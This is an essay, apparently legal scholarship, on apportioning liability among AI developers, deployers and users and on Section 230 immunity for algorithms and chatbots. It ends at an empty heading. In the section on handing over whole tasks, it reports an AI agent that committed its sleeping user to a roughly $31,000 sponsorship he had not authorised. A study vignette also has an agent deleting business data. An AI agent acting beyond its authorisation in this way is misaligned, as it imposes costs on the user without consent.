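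It's not obvious what "strength" means here. But-for causation is a yes-or-no question, and a jury that reaches this stage has already answered yes for everyone. Jurors can still ask how directly the conduct led to the injury, or how much of the danger it created. Paul Edelman, a professor of mathematics and law at Vanderbilt University, complained that scholars had not explained how juries should make these comparisons, or even whether they should measure negligence in absolute or relative terms. The wording also differs between states. Texas jurors assign each person a percentage of responsibility for "causing or contributing to cause" the harm, as vLex's *Determination of Percentage of Responsibility* explains, and they must include people who have already settled and some who are not defendants.

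The kind of algorithm is not on the Restatement's list, but it can still affect the verdict through the conduct that jurors blame. In version B, a developer that trained the model on hospital records it knew used the wrong unit deserves a larger share than one whose careful checks missed the problem. The developer in version A would also deserve a larger share if a nurse had reported the wrong cell in the table and nobody fixed it.

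### Dividing by causation alone

In a 1980 *Columbia Law Review* article, Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold proposed that courts divide damages by relative causal contribution, judged by how probable each party's conduct made the harm. Jurors would then not have to put a number on blame. David Kaye and Mikel Aickin criticised their formulas, and Rizzo and Arnold replied in *Causal Apportionment* (1986) that the critics had misunderstood probabilistic causation.

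The modern version of the idea divides a loss using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. If the contributors joined one at a time, each would add some amount to the loss. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so each contributor's share of the loss is the average of the amounts it adds across all possible orders.

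Suppose the dosing software wrongly recommends 50 milligrams every day, and the clinic has disabled a check that would have caught the error after the first dose. If the check had been working, the developer's error would have caused $20,000 of loss. If the software had been correct but the check disabled, a smaller staff error would have gone undetected and caused $10,000 of loss. Together, the two failures cause $100,000 of loss.

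| Order | Developer adds | Clinic adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer first, then clinic | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Clinic first, then developer | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Average | $55,000 | $45,000 |

The developer therefore bears $55,000 and the clinic $45,000.

But-for causation can't produce this division. Without the developer's error the loss would have been $10,000, so the error is a but-for cause of $90,000. The disabled check is likewise a but-for cause of $80,000. Together these come to $170,000, far more than the patient lost. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) caps what each injurer can owe at the but-for amount, which still leaves a wide range of possible splits.

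### Putting blame back in

Splitting the loss into three parts gives the same answer. The developer's error alone would have caused $20,000 of the loss, the disabled check alone would have caused $10,000, and the remaining $70,000 required both. The Shapley value assigns each party the loss it would have caused alone plus half of the $70,000.

Blame can enter at this point, because nothing forces a court to divide the $70,000 equally. If the jury thinks the developer was three times as blameworthy as the clinic, the developer's bill is:

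$20,000 + ¾ × $70,000 = $72,500

The clinic then pays $27,500. If the clinic was instead three times as blameworthy as the developer, perhaps because it disabled the check after two warnings, the developer pays $37,500 and the clinic pays $62,500.

This is a weighted Shapley value. Ferey and Dehez argue in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) that it matches the Restatement's procedure, which first divides damages by causation where it can and then divides the rest by responsibility. American courts have long divided damages by causation when injuries are separable. In an example from the previous Restatement, which Schachtman Law quotes, two people independently shoot a man at the same time, one in the arm and one in the leg, and the law treats the wounds as separate injuries.

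The method also limits each contributor's share. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, define a judgment as acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that the acceptable judgments are exactly those given by the weighted values. In the dosing case, the developer's share has to fall between $20,000 and $90,000. A jury that gave the developer 95% out of dislike would charge it $5,000 more than its error could have added to the damages, whatever order the contributions were counted in. A judge could use the calculation to catch such a verdict, even if the jurors never saw the calculation.

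The Shapley value can also divide responsibility when a doctor's chart and the software both give the wrong figure of 50. Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply it to this kind of problem in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. If either error alone would have caused the full $100,000 in harm, whichever is counted first adds all of it and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders makes each party's share $50,000.

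The court can observe the $100,000, but it must estimate the $20,000 and the $10,000 because they describe things that never happened. If the developer's expert says that the check would have prevented all the harm from the error, the first estimate falls to zero and the developer's share falls to $45,000. If the clinic's expert says that even one bad dose would have cost $60,000, the developer's share rises to $75,000. Each additional contributor increases the number of estimates needed. With a model maker, an application builder, a clinic and a nurse, the calculation needs 15 figures, of which the court can observe one.

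Engineers can rerun the software with the check switched on to see how many doses it would have stopped, but they can't rerun the patient's illness. Jurors who follow section 8 are also guessing, but a percentage of responsibility doesn't look like a measurement the way $55,000 does.

### The Tesla verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how an American jury divides responsibility between a driving system and its user. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She was killed and he was badly injured.

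McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. But according to a 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV without giving an audio alert or applying the emergency brakes.

The victims' lawyers said the design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't suited to, didn't use cameras to check that they were watching the road, and didn't make the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee was the sole cause because he admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. This resembles the argument that his recklessness was a superseding cause.

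In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Reuters (2025) reported that McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, so the judgment leaves about $86 million of the victims' loss uncovered. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would have owed that too.

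It mattered that the victims were bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. If McGee had been the one injured and a jury had used the same percentages, he could have recovered at most a third of his loss, and nothing in a state that bars recovery by plaintiffs who are at least 50% or 51% at fault.

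Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla, and Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. Tesla says the limit should be based on its own share of the compensatory award, after the reduction for McGee's fault. That would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, while a limit based on the full $129 million compensatory award would not reduce them.

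The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, argues that the verdict turns manufacturers into insurers against reckless users. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that aren't there, and get hit from behind. The braking argument is a good objection to one of the three proposed features, but it has little bearing on driver monitoring, because a system that lets drivers relax their attention creates a foreseeable risk that they will look away.

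The 33% figure is hard to test because the jury only had to settle on a number. It did not have to estimate how likely a driver-monitoring camera was to make McGee look up, or how much worse his conduct was than Tesla's. The technique behind Autopilot didn't determine the figure either, and one proposed fix, restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, needs little more than a map and a rule.

### Handing over the whole task

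McGee looked away for a few seconds, but people who use AI agents may hand over a task and go to bed. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses this case to propose a way of dividing responsibility between users and developers. If the user controls each step, the agent is only a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the agent goes beyond anything the user approved, responsibility shifts towards the developer. In intermediate cases, where the user sets a goal and the agent picks the means, or the agent gives advice and the user acts on it, courts would ask who controlled what and who relied on whom. Heyneman had authorised the agent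 to contact people, but not to spend $31,000.

Yao takes a contribution approach and explicitly rejects a classification based on the system's internal architecture. Courts would assess contributions from the log of the interaction, which usually exists. The log can show where the agent departed from its instructions, but it may not show whether the developer should pay 60% or 90%.

### When jurors blame the machine

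An AI system can't be a defendant or hold a share of legal fault, but ordinary people may still want to assign it some of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short stories about generative AI. In one, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it. In another, an AI agent deletes a business's data.

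Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the researchers used a live calculator to teach participants how the law turns percentages into money, and asked them to divide the fault a third time.

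In the first stage, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. They did so more often when the deployer had also helped cause the harm. People who thought of everyday AI systems as more humanlike were barely more likely to blame the AI, which is some evidence against the worry that jurors will punish a system for seeming like a person.

Three participants gave identical first answers to the manuscript story and then went different ways:

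| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (all three) | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| Second answer, participant 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Second answer, participant 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

On a $100,000 loss with several liability, the deployer would pay $55,000 under Participant 1's allocation, which moved all of the AI's blame to the deployer. It would pay $47,000 under Participant 2's, which spread the AI's blame among the other parties in proportion to their shares, as several states do with a bankrupt defendant's share. It would pay $30,000 under Participant 3's, which shifted some of the deployer's blame to the victim and the user.

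In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the deployer did not absorb all of the AI's share. This figure includes people like participant 2, who did nothing odd. It measures unfairness only if the deployer should have taken all of that share, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that view. The better figure is the 27% of answers (26) in which the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share. Even this counts shifts in only one direction, and some people probably change their numbers whenever they are asked twice.

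The thresholds had little effect. In the final stage, 10 of 258 answers from people who had learned a rule with a threshold crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Across all four rules, the share of answers favourable to the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect. The few people who crossed a threshold seldom admitted why. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

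Real juries may respond to the rule more strongly than the participants in the experiment did. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 comparison of verdicts by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the responsibility in states where that would end the claim, though the two kinds of state may differ in other ways. But the participants in the experiment had already committed to a number twice before they heard the rule, and many of their numbers were far from a threshold. They also heard no arguments from lawyers and had no other jurors to persuade.

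Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Under this rule, a victim could collect from a solvent deployer even if jurors had shifted blame to a user with no money. The rule would not help when the blame went only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI.

Courts could also add the AI's share to the deployer's, as they do with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court combined the two shares into 64%, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold. But employers answer for a worker's wrongful acts, and an AI system can't be careless in the legal sense. Adding its share to the deployer's could therefore make a careful deployer pay, which amounts to strict liability.

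The recommendation would tie the rule to a technique, since it covers generative AI and not other software. The experiment doesn't support that limit. A clinic that relies on a mistyped table is just as likely to be unable to pay as one that relies on generative AI. Jurors may be less inclined to blame a spreadsheet than a chatbot, but the experiment didn't test this because all four stories involved generative AI.

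## When does a platform lose immunity for what its system does?

A jury can make a platform pay a share of the damages only if Section 230 doesn't bar the claim. Most of the cases concern subsection (c)(1), which prohibits courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied.

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly because of a ruling that penalised a company for moderating. Prodigy, an early online service, removed offensive posts from its message boards. After an anonymous user accused a brokerage firm of fraud, a New York judge decided in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that moderating had made Prodigy a publisher, potentially liable for what it left up. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress wanted services to moderate, so it protected them from liability for users' posts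 whether or not they moderated.

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A platform that helps to create or develop a post is therefore a content provider too, and can't rely on Section 230 for that post. It is hard to decide what counts as helping.

### The Barnes test

The Ninth Circuit covers California, so it hears many of the cases against big platforms. It uses a three-step test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details, and men she did not know began turning up at her office. After she had asked Yahoo several times to remove the profiles, an executive promised to deal with them, but nothing happened for about two months.

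Under the *Barnes* test, Section 230 protects a defendant if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker;
3. the information came from somebody else.

Platforms usually meet the first requirement for Section 230 immunity, which is that they provide an "interactive computer service". *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (Holmes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, lists Craigslist, Zoom, the web-hosting company GoDaddy and broadband providers among the services that courts have found to qualify.

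At the second step, judges look at the duty the defendant allegedly broke, not the name of the claim. Barnes said Yahoo had carelessly failed to take the profiles down. Deciding what to take down is a publisher's job, so that claim failed. She also said Yahoo had broken its promise to her. The duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on being a publisher, so the court let her pursue that claim.

The distinction can be very fine. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), an unpublished decision of 3 November, a woman sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram, alleging that its algorithms had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable people. The judges held that Section 230 barred this theory, along with her claims that Instagram failed to verify users' ages and identities and to warn them about traffickers. But she could still argue that Instagram needed a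 better tool for reporting trafficking, because Meta could improve the tool without necessarily having to monitor posts. On the court's reasoning, only what the duty itself requires matters, even if a sensible company would do more and a report is useless in practice unless somebody looks at the post.

### Drop-down menus and an empty box

The phrase "material contribution" appears at the third step. Roommates.com matched people with a spare room to people looking for one. Before searching, users had to choose answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and say what they would accept in a roommate on the same points. Two California fair-housing groups sued, arguing that this violated housing discrimination laws.

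In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled mostly against the company. It had no immunity for the questions it wrote, the profiles it built from the compulsory answers, or the search system that used those answers to decide which listings each user saw.

The profile page also had an empty box for additional comments, where some users typed openly racist requirements. The company kept its immunity for these comments because it had not asked for or required them.

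Judge Alex Kozinski's majority opinion drew a general rule from this, the material contribution test. A website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Kozinski gave the example of a user who writes that somebody did not steal a work of art. An editor who corrects the spelling keeps immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" loses it, because the deletion turns an innocent message into a libel.

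The opinion also gave later courts the idea of "neutral tools", meaning features that people can use for lawful or unlawful purposes. An ordinary search engine doesn't contribute to discrimination when someone types "white roommate" into it. The company's search system was different because the company had chosen the allegedly unlawful criteria and required everyone to supply them.

Roommates.com lost its immunity over a menu of fixed answers, a very simple piece of software. It still won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws didn't cover a person's choice of roommate. Losing immunity only meant that a court had to decide whether the company had done anything unlawful.

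### A reply from a drug dealer

Experience Project was a site where anonymous users joined groups to discuss things they had been through. In 2015 Wesley Greer asked in a group about heroin in Jacksonville, Florida, where he could buy some. The site emailed him when another user replied. He bought heroin from that user and died soon afterwards because it contained fentanyl.

His mother, Kristanalea Dyroff, sued the site's owner, arguing that the site's machine-learning algorithms analysed what users wrote and steered them into groups about drugs. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims. The court described recommendations and notifications as "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others", not as content themselves. Users typed into blank boxes, and the site neither required nor suggested posts about buying drugs.

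So the platform kept its immunity for a learned system that analyzed each user, although another platform had lost immunity for a set of menus. The email may well have been a but-for cause of Greer's death, since he might never have seen the reply without it, but the court didn't need to consider that.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The same reasoning came up in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, a case about a much larger harm. The plaintiffs are two women from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, whom soldiers and civilians drove from their homes. They sued on behalf of themselves and other Rohingya for at least $150 billion.

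The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had worked with phone companies to pre-load Facebook on phones sold in Myanmar, which brought tens of millions of people onto it. Few of its moderators could handle posts from the country, and the interface for reporting a post was only in English. An algorithm that Facebook had introduced in 2009 promoted the posts that got the most reactions. Angry posts got more reactions, so Facebook showed them to more people, who reacted in turn. The people who wrote them saw the likes and comments, which the plaintiffs called "social rewards", and wrote more posts like them. The court gave the example of a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then an invented story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. The story draws furious comments and spreads, and the user stops posting recipes.

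The Ninth Circuit dismissed *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* on 28 April 2026, in a majority opinion by Judge Nelson that the other two judges joined in full (Nelson, 2026). At step two, the plaintiffs said their claim was about a badly designed product. Judge Nelson replied that the alleged defects concerned how Facebook promoted or played down other people's posts, and that under the court's precedents, matching users with content is publishing, even when they never asked for that content. The harm also depended on what the posts said, since nobody claimed that Facebook would have incited violence if its users had posted only harmless material.

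At step three, the judges held that Facebook had not helped to make the posts unlawful. Users wrote in blank boxes, with no guidance from Facebook about what to write, and the plaintiffs did not plausibly allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. The likes and comments came from other users. Even if the system encouraged people to post, Nelson wrote, "nothing about the platform's design contributed to what made those posts illegal or actionable". He added that if the personalised machine learning in *Dyroff* wasn't a material contribution, Facebook's more rudimentary 2009 algorithm couldn't be one either.

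The plaintiffs also argued that the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230, should apply. But their own expert had found no case there against a social media company, and the judges declined to displace the American statute because they thought Myanmar's actual law did too little to reflect the country's interest in protecting its people.

All three judges also signed concurrences complaining that the court's precedents protect platforms too widely, which the next section discusses. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objects that the panel could have decided the case on the trial judge's only ground for dismissal, that the plaintiffs sued too late. That is a fair complaint about the concurrences, but it doesn't weaken the majority opinion, which applied settled precedent. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing by a larger panel,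 and Meta opposed the request in June, according to Curley (2026) in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. In November the court was still following *Dyroff* in the Instagram trafficking case.

### Contribution to what?

In tort, "material contribution" means contributing to the harm, but in a Section 230 case it means contributing to whatever makes the content unlawful. The answers are often opposite, which is why the *Doe 1* ruling can look absurd beside the silica dust case. If a grinder that supplied part of the dust materially contributed to a steel dresser's disease, a feed that spread hatred to millions surely contributed to the violence that followed. The Ninth Circuit didn't deny this, but it was answering the Section 230 question.

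Suppose the stranger's post telling people to take 50 milligrams of a drug would reach 100 people in a newest-first feed, but a ranking algorithm shows it to 100,000, and one reader in 10,000 follows the advice.

expected overdoses, newest first = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01

expected overdoses, ranked = 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10

The ranking accounts for 9.99 of the 10 expected overdoses, so under the tort test it contributes nearly all of the harm. A claimant would still need to prove carelessness or a defect, and proximate cause. Under the Section 230 test the ranking contributes nothing, because the number 50 makes the post dangerous, and the stranger typed it before the algorithm did anything.

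Ranking will therefore hardly ever fail the third step, however sophisticated the algorithm or reckless the company. A libel or a threat is normally already unlawful when the user posts it. The exceptions involve laws that prohibit a way of distributing something. A system that hides housing advertisements from women may break a discrimination law even if the advertisements themselves are lawful, which is roughly why the search system in *Roommates.com* lost its immunity along with the menus.

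There is a good practical argument for requiring more than a contribution to the harm. Every way of ordering posts, including newest first, puts some of them at the top, so if contributing were enough, any service that displayed posts could lose its protection. The argument from the statute's text is weaker. Congress wrote "creation or development", and "development" presumably covers something beyond writing the words, which could include promoting a post to a thousand times as many readers. The judges in *Roommates.com* reasonably chose a narrower meaning because the broad one would have eliminated the immunity, but Congress hadn't specified that meaning.

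### The speed filter

A platform can also lose immunity at the second step, even if no one shows that it helped write anything. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at more than 110 mph and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 mph, and the parents alleged the company knew this.

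In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the parents of boys killed in a high-speed crash sue over Snapchat's speed filter. They claimed that Snap had designed a dangerous product, and Snap could have removed the filter without altering or deleting anything users had posted. The danger came from the driver's interaction with Snap's own feature, whether or not anyone ever looked at the picture.

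| Case | What the system did | Alleged part in the harm | Part in making content unlawful | Immune? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roommates.com*, menus | Made users state preferences about sex and children | Shut people out of housing | Yes | No |
| *Roommates.com*, comments box | Displayed whatever users typed | Discouraged applicants | None | Yes |
| *Dyroff* | Recommended groups by machine learning and emailed replies | Put a buyer in touch with a dealer | None | Yes |
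| *Doe 1* | Ranked posts by engagement | Spread incitement | None | Yes |
| *Lemmon* | Displayed the user's speed | Encouraged speeding | No unlawful post involved | No |

The two platforms that lost immunity lost it over a form and a speedometer. Nothing in the table suggests that more advanced software makes a platform more likely to lose immunity. The platform in *Dyroff* had the most advanced software of the five and kept its immunity.

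The social media addiction cases fall between *Lemmon* and *Doe 1*. An endless feed is the platform's own feature, like the speed filter, but it affects users only if it contains posts. In the federal cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote compulsive use, but not claims about weak parental controls or accounts that are hard to delete. In the state cases, Judge Kuhl allowed the K.G.M. jury to consider endless feeds.

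State supreme courts have mostly been less willing to grant platforms immunity. Massachusetts' highest court let the state's case over Instagram proceed in April 2026 because the alleged harm came from Meta's design of the platform, not the information on it, as Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports. Nevada's highest court ruled similarly two weeks later, and Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to review it. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) counts eight appellate courts on Meta's side and four on the other.

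Meta mainly argues that publishing has always included decisions about presentation. A newspaper decides which story goes on the front page and how to keep people reading, and Meta says a platform makes the same sort of decision when it chooses endless scrolling over a page of 20 photos. Meta also says the Nevada court contradicted itself, because if these choices are Meta's own and so outside Section 230, they must also be its own speech, which the First Amendment protects.

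The first argument describes publishers well, but Section 230 doesn't cover everything a publisher does. A newspaper that printed on toxic paper would be liable to its readers, even though choosing paper is part of publishing. The second argument assumes that whatever a company does itself is expression. The speed filter seems to be a counterexample, since it's hard to see what Snap was expressing by it. The better question is the one that decided *Lemmon*, whether the company could remove the danger without interfering with anyone's posts. On that question, an endless feed looks more like the speed filter than the ranking in *Doe 1* does, because Meta could add a stopping point that applied equally to every post.

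### An immunity that doesn't prevent the trial

Platforms in the Ninth Circuit can no longer appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects a Section 230 defence. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which the Ninth Circuit decided on 10 August, Meta relied on another part of the statute, which deals with inconsistent state laws. That part rules out liability under such laws and also provides that "no cause of action may be brought". Meta argued that if the ban on liability already protects a company from having to pay, the other phrase must protect it from being sued.

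The Ninth Circuit rejected Meta's argument. It reasoned that Congress might have mentioned causes of action to cover lawsuits seeking a court order instead of money, or might have been repeating itself to be safe. When Congress wants to spare someone a trial, it can say so explicitly, as it did in a statute on public health emergencies that makes the people it covers "immune from suit and liability". The court also pointed out that the House's version of the bill lacked the phrase Meta relied on, and that the committee that added it described its changes as minor.

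Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) uses the same drafting history to argue the opposite, that Congress deliberately added the phrase to stop lawsuits before they started. The phrase fits that reading slightly better than the court allowed. But federal courts generally allow only one appeal, at the end of a case, and an exception normally needs clearer wording. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to decide the point, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

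A platform that can't immediately appeal a Section 230 loss mostly loses time and secrecy. *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, notes that the companies try hard to avoid discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over internal documents. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts about 2,400 federal cases that could now go forward. Meta settled with 29 states within the month, before anyone knew how much of the litigation Section 230 would eventually have stopped. EFF worries that smaller services, which can't afford years of litigation even if they would win, may remove users' lawful posts to avoid it. This risk is real, but it arises only where a trial judge has already decided that Section 230 doesn't bar the claim.

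### When the system supplies the words

In all of these cases, either a person wrote the harmful words or there were no harmful words. Generative systems change the facts at step three because the platform's own software may write the words.

Courts have already faced this question in advertising cases. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements alleged that Meta had sought out dubious advertisers and helped them target vulnerable users. The Ninth Circuit held that Meta had not materially contributed to what made the advertisements unlawful, because the advertisers had written the lies.

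In *Forrest v. Meta*, the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over fake investment advertisements that used his face, alleging that Meta's advertising tools had helped create them. In 2024, a federal trial judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the parties disputed whether the tools were neutral and scammers had misused them, or whether the tools had contributed to the advertisements' content.

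The same court took a similar approach in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide. In both cases the judges treated how much Meta's tools had contributed as a question of fact and set no fixed rule. Neither decision means that Meta is liable, or even that it will finally lose its immunity, but the plaintiffs have a chance to find out what the tools did.

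Crowell & Moring compares these with a third case from the same court, *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the judge held that using generative AI to moderate users' posts did not remove the platform's protection. Together, the cases suggest that a platform can use a generative model and stay immune if the model only decides which posts to take down, but may lose its protection if the model rewrites them, even if the technique is identical.

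As of August 2026, no American appeals court had decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, according to a survey by Crowell & Moring. It probably doesn't cover most of them. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and choosing other people's content and wouldn't be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. A remark in oral argument and the later opinions of two legislators aren't binding, but the statute's text supports them, because a developer whose chatbot composes a paragraph looks responsible at least "in part" for creating it.

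The companies counter that a language model only rearranges what other people have written. Courts have protected some automated rearranging. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name on Google and found an excerpt that placed it next to the words "indecency with a child". The words came from the listing for a different case, which appeared just before his in a legal document. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), another appeals court protected Google when it turned the false addresses of scam locksmiths into pins on a map, even though Google had made the pins itself.

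In both cases, though, Google's software took the misleading content from someone else. The words were in the document, and the false addresses came from the scammers. When a chatbot invents a criminal conviction or a drug dose, nobody else supplied the false claim. Other people wrote its training data, but a novelist also learns words from other people and is still the author of the novel. The counter-argument is much stronger when the model repeats what a user told it. If someone pastes in a libellous letter and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, the chatbot is close to Kozinski's editor who corrects the spelling.

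A company without Section 230 immunity can still win the case. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling money. OpenAI won in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, and the judge thought a reasonable reader who had seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes wouldn't have taken it as fact.

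### Munich and Air Canada

Courts outside the United States don't apply Section 230, so their decisions can directly address whose words an AI system produces. In 2026 a court in Munich ruled that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, are Google's own statements. European Union law, now in the Digital Services Act, also protects companies that host other people's material, but the protection covers only information that users of the service provide, not the company's own statements.

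The ruling has a precedent in German law from before generative AI. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" when people typed in a businessman's name. Autocomplete at the time drew on other users' searches and generated no sentences, but the court still treated the suggestions as Google's own content. It held Google liable only if it failed to act after learning of a violation, because nobody could expect a search engine to check every suggestion in advance. A court could likewise treat a summary as the platform's own content and consider the difficulty of checking it when setting the platform's duty of care.

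*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline tried to blame its chatbot, supports the same conclusion. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt wanted to fly to the funeral. The airline's chatbot said that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's web page with the correct policy, which allowed no refunds after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that Moffatt should have read that page.

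British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The decision doesn't record how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no evidence about it. The result would have been the same whether it was a language model or a carelessly written script.

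### A missing decimal point

These rulings on generated output depend on who supplied the words. This test is easy to confuse with a rule about technique, because language models compose words and older software usually displayed someone else's. One way to separate the two is to keep the words the same and change the software.

Suppose a user posts correct advice to take "5.0 milligrams" of the drug, and the platform displays a shortened version that says "50 milligrams". The error could come from a language model that gets the dose wrong or from a one-line script that strips out punctuation to save space. Either way, the user supplied a safe dose and the platform's software made it dangerous, so the platform would lose immunity, as would Kozinski's editor, who deleted one word and created a libel. If the user had written "50 milligrams" and the software had passed it on unchanged, the platform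 would have a good claim to immunity with either kind of software. But a model that added its own endorsement ("a dose of 50 milligrams is safe") would again be supplying something new.

Summaries of many posts are harder cases. A model might combine 40 user posts, none of them false, into a false sentence. *O'Kroley* favours the platform here, since Google's excerpt also misled people by putting true things together. But Google had displayed an extract from an existing document, with the words in their original order. A system that writes a new sentence determines how the pieces of information relate to one another, and here that relation is what is false. A program that filled in a fixed template from the same 40 posts, such as "most users recommend" followed by the highest number it found, would also determine that relation.

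## Should immunity depend on how advanced the recommendation algorithm is?

In the Ninth Circuit, a platform that only ranks other people's posts keeps its immunity. The three judges who applied that rule in *Doe 1 v. Meta*, the Rohingya case, all thought it went too far. They had to follow the court's earlier decisions, so they dismissed the claims and wrote two concurrences about how the law should change. Judge Ryan Nelson thinks a platform with an advanced, personalised algorithm has a weaker claim to immunity than one with a crude ranking. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, thinks the kind of algorithm makes no difference.

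### The two concurrences

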